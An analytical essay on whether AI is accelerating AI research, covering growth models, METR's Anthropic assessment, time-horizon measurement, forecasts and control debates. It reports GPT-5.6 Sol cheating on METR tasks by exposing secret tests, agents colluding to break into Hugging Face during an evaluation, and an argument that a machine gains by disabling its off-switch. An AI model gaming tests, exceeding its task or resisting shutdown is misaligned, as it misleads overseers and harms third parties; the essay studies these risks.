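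The point about chess is the weakest of these, because it depends on the units. A player who gains 400 points on the usual rating scale becomes a ten-to-one favourite against a former equal, so a steady rise in rating multiplies the odds by ten every 400 points. The objection about ideas is stronger, but it leaves out how fast research effort could grow once developers can copy their AI researchers. The acceleration also doesn't have to last, since a few years of it could take AI well past people. The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer in general, because their effect depends on how far one input can replace another.

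### A simple growth model

Economists have a standard way to set harder ideas against greater effort. Let $A$ be the level of AI technology, for example how much capability a laboratory gets from a given amount of computing power, and let $L$ be the research effort. Then

$$\text{growth rate of } A = c\, L^{a} A^{-b}.$$

The exponent $a$ describes how much extra effort helps, $b$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology advances, and $c$ is a constant.

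While people do the research, $L$ grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. In chip research, for example, effort rose 18-fold between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, or a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times. For the growth rate to have stayed constant, $b$ must have been about a fifth of $a$.

Suppose that AI does the research and that $L$ rises in proportion to $A$. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{a-b}$, and each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{-(a-b)}$ times as long as the last. That factor is about 0.87 when $a-b = 0.2$ and about 1.15 when $a-b = -0.2$. In the table, the first doubling in each case takes twelve months.

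| $a-b$ | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 20.9 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |

In the first row, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 7.7 years. No physical process can do that, so some limit not in the formula would have to end the growth. The last row shows no explosion, but the technology still improves about a thousandfold in twenty years.

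If AI research resembled chip design, with $b$ only a fifth of $a$, then $a-b$ would be positive, and Thorstad's best example would count against his argument. But this relies on the weak assumption that research effort $L$ rises in proportion to $A$. Chips with twice as many transistors don't do twice as much research. If effort rises only as $A^k$, the exponent becomes $ka-b$. With the chip figures, this is positive when $k$ exceeds one fifth, which means that each doubling of the technology raises research effort by more than about 15%. That is a modest requirement for a technology that does research, but nobody has measured $k$ well.

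### Scarce computing power and slow experiments

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally, so total effort depends on the square root of each. If the computing power for experiments stays fixed while AI labour grows in proportion to $A$, effort grows only as $\sqrt{A}$, and the exponent falls from $a-b$ to $a/2-b$. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.3$, it drops from 0.2 to −0.05. The shortage of computing power therefore turns explosive growth into a mild slowdown, in which each doubling takes 3.5% longer than the last.

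In this version, more thinking always helps a little, but a stricter bottleneck sets a ceiling. If a new generation of models takes six months, and three of those go on a training run that nobody can shorten, then by Amdahl's law instant research would only double the pace. Laboratories can loosen both limits by buying more chips or by finding algorithms that need less computing power, which let them run more experiments on the same chips. But they can't see what a very large training run produces until somebody has done one.

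### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside measurement of the loop comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied internal data at Anthropic, including unreleased models' scores, training figures and employee polls, and interviewed about 15 people. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

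The main public evidence is a graph of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Around October 2025 the line becomes 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The graph includes three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for its model Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its own higher figure to the inclusion of these newer models. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is therefore poor evidence that the pace increased between the two estimates.

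METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though it is very uncertain about this estimate, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the timing fits, since the line bends at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. One researcher told METR that colleagues found promising directions just by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing what worked. People still ran the research, and Claude mostly assisted them.

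However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models were less tuned to the tests. Ord also reaches 1.4, but by treating the jump from Anthropic's Mythos model, which came from a much larger training run, as a one-off gain. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR relied mainly on other evidence. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

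The steps on the index also aren't necessarily equal, so "twice as fast" is a loose description. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, but these lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, and other abilities may not have sped up as much. Such measures could also understate acceleration. METR notes that mathematics scores have hardly accelerated, although models have started to settle famous open problems.

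Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most persuasive, so outsiders cannot examine it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that redacting them makes METR's work harder to check. His reasons are plausible, but readers have to trust METR's judgement, particularly on the 80% figure.

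Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress. In August the company said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and in September it still reported no sustained doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought that they might already have crossed the threshold. Rodriguez writes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. Anthropic has since declared in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

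### One doubling of pace or many

The pace of AI progress could double once without doubling again. If models became useful as assistants in late 2025 and then stayed about as useful, progress would have sped up once and then continued at the faster pace. With the feedback in the growth model, the pace would keep rising. When $a-b = 0.2$, the growth rate doubles only after the technology has improved 32-fold, and it continues to rise after that. A single bend in a trend line isn't enough to tell whether progress has sped up once or has begun to keep accelerating.

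Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a reason to expect an increase. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She starts from two sources of progress, more computing power for training and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half and only the algorithms have sped up, they must now improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because half of three plus half of one is two. Improving algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two count equally, tripling the rate of improvement with the same growth in experiments takes $3^2$, or nine, times the labour. Allowing for less extreme assumptions, Cotra puts the range at four to nine times. She then raises her estimate for today to about ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster.

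On this account, AI has to help more and more just to hold the new pace, so a pace that lasts is a sign that AI's help is growing. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the uncertain factor of two, and squaring that factor magnifies any error in it. If AI had sped up algorithms by only 1.4 times, the same rule would give a labour gain of about two times.

Cotra finds some support in polls of Anthropic's staff. People with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR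 (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and for counting a missing answer as a "no".

METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that was likely to stop further progress within twelve months. It isn't confident about this because its view changed several times as it received more information.

### What the developers measure

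Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", which means doing the work while people supervise. The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure needs an outside check. The index measures Claude's share of the work, which doesn't show how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The index leaves out how much Claude speeds up the remaining 74%, where people lead and models assist.

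Counting code is even less informative, because a model can write a lot of code for an experiment that wasn't worth doing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported about eight times as much code per engineer as before, but warned that this overstates the real gain.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's coding agents finish real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Staff chose which tasks to hand over and may choose harder ones as the agents improve, so the trend could understate progress.

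OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply labour by about 1.7, far below Anthropic's 12. By Cotra's square-root rule, a multiplier of 1.7 would make algorithms advance only 1.3 times as fast. People don't always know what they would trade, but they are less likely to answer that question carelessly than one about how productive they feel.

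In the same OpenAI research, staff who work on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Pretraining specialists had worked out some decisions with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. The article adds that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch's index, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That would be about 1.2 times as fast, although the two figures come from different versions of the index.

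OpenAI's log-perplexity figures show a much sharper turn in 2026. According to The Free Press Journal, Pachocki attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only part to automation. He also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models, and that a rapid series of basic advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027". In his experience, simple ideas in deep learning often go unnoticed for years, and a model that tries thousands of them might find many at once. This contradicts Thorstad, who expects the easy ideas to be gone. The advances are so far only a prediction, based mainly on what OpenAI's models have done in mathematics.

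### Why time horizons have become hard to read

For years the best-known graph of AI progress has been METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person takes. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length $t$:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

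Here $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that it reached 80% success only on tasks of up to 27 minutes. Those two points give a $\beta$ of about 0.58, a shallow curve which predicts that the model would still finish about a third of 16-hour tasks.

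*Time Horizon 1.1*, published by METR in January 2026, lists time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recent estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. If the horizon started at 16 hours and doubled every four months, it would reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, in a little over two years.

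Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticized people in 2025 for taking the graph as proof that AGI was five years away. A model with a five-hour horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for an afternoon, because the tasks used to measure the horizon are self-contained and have clear answers. An employee relies on months of knowledge about the firm and often has to work out what the task is.

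Since then, the graph has also become hard to interpret. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable because its test set has too few long tasks.

Cheating also makes a model's time horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted these runs as successes, counted them as failures or excluded them. Finding these loopholes takes capability, but these runs don't show how long a task the model can complete without cheating.

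METR has responded with longer and less tidy tasks. In September METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 five of them, including a competition to train a small language model quickly on a fixed budget and a test of how well it judges arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave a broader update in November. Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but did worse where the work needed judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff found none of them useful. If choosing a worthwhile experiment stays this hard for models, the need for human judgement will limit the pace of AI research, however fast the agents write code.

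Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work already contradicts the graph, using data from OpenAI and Google on what agents achieve inside the companies. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the leading forecasts implied, and that the gap keeps widening.

OpenAI's four success rates allow a rough check. If METR's curve applies to them, and the tasks sit in the middle of each range, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose from about 13 minutes to 16. Naam is therefore right that reliability has barely changed and that horizons are far shorter on real tasks than on METR's set. But at 50% success, the growth is almost as fast as METR's. Four numbers are too few to show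 much more, especially since the mix of tasks may have changed.

Which time horizon matters for the feedback loop depends on how much is lost when an agent fails. A researcher can have an agent try ten ideas that are cheap to test and keep the one that works, so a 50% success rate is enough. An agent managing a training run that costs millions has to be right nearly every time.

### Forecasts and what they count

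Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive often refer to different events. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus asks about two milestones. Its "weakly general" AI is a single system that passes a fairly easy Turing test, a language puzzle and a school mathematics exam, and also learns an old video game. Its "first general AI system" must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it as a machine, and must also assemble a model car.

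| Forecaster | Event | Median date | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI as defined above, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | April–May 2026 |
| The institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | July 2026 |

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, studies stages in the automation of AI research. In the darker ending of its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, by the end of 2027 AI is superintelligent, which the group defines as much better than the best person at every cognitive task. In the scenario, a speed-up like the one METR reported happens in early 2027, so real progress may be a few months ahead. Members of the group have since published later dates, and Cotra thinks METR's finding, taken at face value,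 points to much shorter timelines than theirs.

The panels in the table answered before METR's report on Anthropic appeared, and several specialists have changed their forecasts since. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong and that the report makes superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely. Shlegeris puts the chance that a company builds superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's index and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

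These people follow AI risk for a living and largely read one another, so their revisions aren't independent evidence. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the experts on its own panel substantially underestimate progress. Different definitions don't explain the gap between one year and twenty-four, because a superintelligence would outperform nearly every professional in the institute's list of occupations as soon as it was built. Anyone who gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year must therefore expect AGI far sooner than the panel does.

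## What follows if advanced AI lacks general reasoning

Advanced AI could lack general reasoning and still beat people at designing drugs, finding faults in software and translating contracts. Each system would do well only on the kinds of problems its developers prepared it for. There might be thousands of specialized systems, as Drexler expected in 2019, or a few broad models with major gaps in their abilities. Either way, people would have to decide which tasks to trust these systems with.

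### Why bounded tasks might be easier to control

Much of the worry about very capable machines is about what they might do to reach a goal. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked around 1990 that a machine told to play the best possible chess might turn everything within reach into chess-playing hardware. Bostrom argued more generally that an agent with any of a wide range of long-term goals has reasons to keep itself running, protect its goals from change and gather resources.

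Drexler answers that this applies only to goals about the future. A program that translates a sentence is finished once the sentence is translated, so owning a data centre next year wouldn't help it. Making the program more intelligent doesn't widen its goal, and he writes that well-optimised components will spend no time on anything outside their tasks.

Separate services are also easier to inspect. A developer can test a vision component by itself, freeze it, limit the information that reaches it and wipe its memory between jobs. A developer has few such controls over a single agent that rewrites itself, and that agent might behave well during a test only because doing so serves its later plans.

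Drexler's most ambitious claim is that systems nobody trusts individually can check one another. Some propose answers and others look for faults, so a deception succeeds only if every critic misses it or colludes. If each of $k$ critics independently catches a bad answer with probability $q$, they all miss it with probability $(1-q)^k$. Four such critics that each catch 70% of bad answers would together miss about 0.8%.

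This depends heavily on the word "independently". If a share $s$ of bad answers falls into a blind spot common to all the critics, the share that gets through is

$$s + (1-s)(1-q)^k .$$

With $s$ at 5%, four critics let through 5.8%, and ten still let through 5%. Drexler therefore asks for critics with different training, information and roles. Companies often use copies of one model as sub-agents instead, and these copies are likely to share its blind spots.

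An incident in July 2026 accidentally tested part of the argument. During an evaluation of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. One of the conditions that Drexler says make collusion easier is that a plan can succeed without everybody's help, and this attack went ahead without some 500 of the agents.

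The evaluation was a bounded task, but METR judged that the attack's main purpose was to find out how the scoring program worked. This behavior is a modest version of Minsky's chess problem. The incident doesn't refute Drexler's design for narrow services, because these were general-purpose agents, but it does show that giving a system a bounded task isn't enough to keep it from acting outside that task.

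### How services turn into agents

Drexler concedes much of the case against his view. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he warns that linked services might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed.

A shop could link separate services that forecast demand, write advertisements and set prices, under a small program that keeps whatever raised last week's profit. Each service does a bounded job, but the loop runs for years and may end up frightening elderly customers because that sells alarm systems. Drexler regards open-ended money-making systems as a particularly difficult problem, and many people would want one.

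The owner also has a reason to remove human approvals, since each one takes time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to limit such removals, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. That is plausible when the owner loses money from the mistakes. They acknowledge that market forces were arguably not enough for social media feeds, whose harms are hard to trace to a particular product.

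However, the scenario itself weakens the objection. A loop of specialists has to choose the right specialist for each situation and notice when none fits, but by assumption it can't reason about unfamiliar situations. People trying to stop such an agent could do something it had never encountered. It would be unlikely to take over the world, though it could still do a lot of damage in familiar areas such as fraud and hacking.

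### Harm that needs no general reasoning

Computer security has had superhuman narrow tools for years. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, and finds faults on a scale no person could match. Narayanan and Kapoor point to this history in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) as a reason for calm. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that earlier changes in computer security were painless. When attacks first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

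Their argument is less reassuring for organisations that use software but don't write it. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that criminals can adopt a tool without retraining staff or redesigning workflows. If criminals exploit a new flaw after one week, and a hospital takes six months to install the repair, the hospital is exposed for about 25 weeks. Slow adoption, which softens AI's effect on the labour market, therefore prolongs this exposure. Narayanan and Kapoor name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended.

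Drexler's division of work into bounded tasks gives people more control over a machine's goals, but it can also make misuse harder to detect. An attacker might have one service collect an employee's public posts, another write a friendly email, and a third sort the passwords that come back. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write the email has no information showing whether it is for marketing or fraud, because only the attacker's own program contains the whole plan.

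In biology, an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill that are hard to get from a text. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments screen orders to synthetic-biology companies and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker uses AI. This is a strong reply to fears about a chatbot that repeats published information, but a weaker one to fears about a specialised tool that designs something new, since a list of known hazards wouldn't include the new design. Partly for that reason, they suggest using AI to assess new compounds, so part of the defence would also depend on narrow AI.

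### Misplaced trust

A system with hidden gaps is most dangerous once people trust it. Epic, a maker of hospital software, offered a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. In practice, that information came too late to be useful.

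Researchers exposed Epic's problem in 2021, but tests of language models can be misleading in a similar way. Someone who tested the models in the 2025 BeyondBench study only on small Sudoku grids, for instance, would have had good reason to trust them with standard grids, where they nearly always failed.

A high average can hide the same weakness. A hypothetical medical system that is right on 99% of familiar cases and 40% of unfamiliar ones would score 97.8% on a test where 2% of the cases are unfamiliar. In a hospital where 20% are unfamiliar, perhaps because the patients are older, its accuracy would drop to 87.2%, and its error rate would be nearly six times as high. About 94% of those errors would be in the unfamiliar cases, so a doctor could catch almost all of them by reviewing only that fifth of the patients. But someone would first have to recognise which cases are unfamiliar, and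 the system may not flag them.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring a person to approve every decision, in most settings, either becomes a formality or loses out to something faster and less safe. They prefer methods from older branches of engineering, such as audits, automatic cut-offs, reversible actions, and giving each program only the access it needs. They also mention systems that learn when to pass a case to a person. A lack of general reasoning weakens this method the most, because the system has to recognise the limits of its own experience.

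### Joining, judging and handling exceptions

These gaps would leave people to reconcile the systems' outputs and handle cases the systems don't cover. After a flood, an insurer might use one system to read photographs of a house, another to price the repairs and a third to interpret the policy. An employee would notice that the repairs were priced as if a wall were still standing, when the photographs show it has collapsed. She would also decide what is fair when the policy's wording doesn't cover the case, and call the customer whose claim fits no category.

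Machines in this scenario would struggle with such work because exceptions differ from one another and give them little to practise on. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect human labour to move to the boundaries between AI systems, where people specify what they want and check what they get. They cite Karen Levy's account of lorry drivers, who inspect the vehicle, secure the load, make repairs and deal with customers as well as drive. If motorway driving were automated, people would still have to do most of these tasks.

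But people can keep these tasks and still lose their jobs. If ten claims clerks each spend a fifth of their time on exceptions and machines take over the rest of their work, two clerks can handle all the exceptions. The other eight keep their jobs only if cheaper claims handling brings in five times as much business or the firm finds them other work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect new kinds of work to appear, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. They also report substantial job losses among copywriters and translators, whose work consists largely of the bounded tasks that language models do well. Beginners may also find it harder to learn the job, since people usually learn to judge hard cases by handling easy ones.

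Employment figures don't yet show how AI will affect jobs. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor summarised evidence from the writer Derek Thompson that American unemployment was below 5%, growth was average, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. This counts against claims that AI had already displaced workers on a massive scale. It doesn't show that AI can't do the work, because firms may be slow to adopt it or demand may have grown.

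National averages also hide job losses in small groups. If newcomers to the most exposed occupations made up 1% of the workforce, and a fifth of them lost their jobs and found no others, unemployment would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. Job counts also don't show what tasks people do, so checking whether work is shifting towards making judgements and handling exceptions would take surveys of tasks within each occupation, with separate figures for beginners.

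### Slow diffusion and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor have the most developed policy programme for a world where AI lacks general reasoning, although they don't assume that it will. They argue that AI affects society mainly through deployment, and that firms, professions and laws change slowly however fast the models improve. Electricity took nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says AI may transform the world as much as electricity did, but over decades.

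The programme centres on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. It includes early-warning systems, whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and help for defenders of vital computer networks, all of which would be useful whatever AI turns out to be like. Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, which would limit who can have powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on publishing model weights. AI is harder to restrict than nuclear weapons because the methods for training it are widely known and the cost keeps falling, whereas nuclear treaties could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium. If everyone depends on a few approved models, one flaw can also affect thousands of products at once.

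In 2026 they estimated that freely available models were only months behind the best ones, so restrictions could gain defenders a few months at most. Because that delay is so short, there is good reason to strengthen hospitals and power grids in any case. But a few months could matter a great deal to a hospital that takes half a year to install a fix, so the short delay isn't much of a reason to give up on restrictions. In their later essay, they accept that short-term restrictions might help and admit that the US federal government has a poor record at the sustained work that resilience requires.

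They would regulate AI mostly by its use. A model that suggests a dose of medicine would face medical rules, but the same model would face none when writing a birthday poem. The exception is transparency, which they would require of developers too.

One part of the programme fits this scenario much better than its rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and open models, but say that these might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and change course if the evidence changed, which assumes that governments would notice in time and could still act. (A published model can't be recalled.)

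The post *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects wouldn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies, though it grants that the policy conclusions may be correct. This is a fair objection to the name "normal technology", but the case for better defences doesn't depend on comparing AI with electricity. A review in the law journal Jotwell adds that the argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. A government could accept the whole programme and still regulate these harms.

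### Generality as a legal criterion

The European Union's AI Act also regulates uses, but it bases some of developers' duties on how general their models are. Article 3(63), quoted in a consultation paper by the European Commission (2025), defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", however its maker puts it on the market. The model must also be able to be built into a variety of other products.

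"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission uses the amount of computation in training as a rough guide. Its draft guidelines suggested a threshold of $10^{22}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The final guidelines of July 2025 raised the threshold to $10^{23}$ and apply it to models that generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this amount is typical of a model with a billion parameters trained on a large dataset.

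The rule has exceptions, since a smaller model can count as general-purpose and a larger one may not. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists transcription, image upscaling, weather forecasting and gaming as specialised uses that can take a large model outside the definition. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has "high-impact capabilities", which brings it under stricter rules for systemic risk. A company that modifies somebody else's model can also become its legal provider. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the usual sign is a modification that took more than a third of the original training computation.

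The legal definition requires breadth but not transfer. A model trained separately on each of its many tasks could therefore have significant generality in law but very little in Chollet's sense. The Act's duties for general-purpose models would still apply if advanced AI were broad but uneven, but most models would not be covered if each were a separate specialist. A model that only designed proteins could fall outside these duties even if it were far more dangerous than a chatbot, and Europe would have to rely on its rules about uses or on other laws.

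Generality is a poor measure of danger, but it is still a sensible reason for some legal duties, because a fault in a broad model can spread to every product built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that developers of broad models can't foresee every use, and that rules based on use can also be clumsy. For instance, a law that labels every use of AI in insurance "high-risk" might regulate software that reads scanned forms as strictly as software that rejects claims.

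The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the Act's requirement to report serious incidents has important limits, and that regulators should interpret it according to its purpose so that incidents like the one at Hugging Face are reported.

### Comforting conclusions that don't follow

AI without general reasoning could still improve quickly, because Drexler's specialised services could speed up AI research. General reasoning might also come within reach, since better research tools would help the people trying to build it. A government that closed its safety institutes because machines had failed at unfamiliar problems for ten years would be poorly prepared if machines later succeeded.

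Human control doesn't guarantee good results either. In a 2018 talk, Drexler said he worried less about whether companies could align their AI than about whether the companies themselves were aligned with society's general goals. He imagined military planning services that offer commanders a choice between more damage to the enemy and fewer civilian deaths. Such a service could stay within its task and leave every decision to a person who chooses badly. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect mass surveillance, inequality and concentrated power to matter more than machines that escape control. A system that could only recognise faces would still help a dictator monitor a city.

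## What follows if AI surpasses human intelligence

AI may instead outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, including work unlike anything in its training. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes such a system in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). It has no body but can do whatever a person can do through a computer, such as ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions. It works by itself for weeks at a time, with more skill than the most capable humans. According to Quartz, Amodei describes millions of these systems as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

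### How people could lose control

The argument that people could lose control of such AI has three main premises:

1. A highly intelligent system can have almost any goal.
2. Many goals give a system reasons to acquire resources and to avoid shutdown.
3. People will find it hard to correct a system that is more capable than they are.

If developers get a system's goal slightly wrong, the system may resist correction, according to the second premise, and may succeed, according to the third. It could do so without being conscious or disliking anybody.

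Bostrom calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis. Knowing how to bring something about is different from aiming at it, so a chemist who fully understands a poison can use that knowledge to treat victims or to poison people. Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent mind would recognise what is right. Even so, it might not act on that knowledge, just as people sometimes break promises they know they should keep.

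A more practical objection is that developers don't choose goals at random. Models learn from human writing and then from training meant to make them helpful, so harmful goals could be possible but unlikely. Amodei adds that pessimists tacitly assume the machine will be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". *On the Adolescence of Technology*, an online discussion of his essay, replies that pessimists have argued carefully for this conclusion, and that a machine could pursue a complicated goal just as single-mindedly.

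Amodei's own account of the attack on Hugging Face weakens his objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that OpenAI's agents essentially acted as a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The incident shows that training meant to make models helpful doesn't reliably prevent such behavior, although a single case during a hacking evaluation doesn't show that models usually behave this way.

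The second premise doesn't depend on a fear of death, because being switched off would stop a machine from achieving its goal. Suppose a machine will score 100 points by its own measure if it keeps running, and 0 if somebody switches it off. If it estimates a 10% chance of shutdown, disabling the switch raises its expected score from 90 to 100. This reason is weaker for Drexler's bounded tasks, since a program gains nothing by running after it has finished its job.

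Another answer, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell favours, is to build machines that are unsure what people want. Suppose a machine thinks its plan will do people 10 points of good with probability $p$, and 10 points of harm otherwise. If it goes ahead, the expected result is $20p - 10$. If it lets a person approve or stop the plan, and that person judges wrongly with probability $e$, the expected result is $10p - 10e$. Letting the person decide is better when

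$$p < 1 - e,$$

which means that the person's judgement is more reliable than the machine's confidence in its plan. If the machine is 80% confident and the person is right 90% of the time, deferring is worth 7 points and going ahead is worth 6. At 99% confidence, deferring is worth 8.9 and going ahead 9.8. A machine like this accepts correction while it is unsure but loses its reason to do so as it becomes more certain, which is dangerous if it is certain of something false.

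Critics of the third premise reply that intelligence is not power. The most intelligent people seldom run countries, and intelligence alone does not get a prisoner out of a cell. Machines also depend on power stations, chip factories and the people who maintain them. The critics are right that intelligence achieves nothing without some means of acting, but software has several. It can break into computers, pay people over the internet and persuade them. In the AISI and Oxford study, AI was more persuasive than professionals. Amodei worries that by some time in 2027 a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

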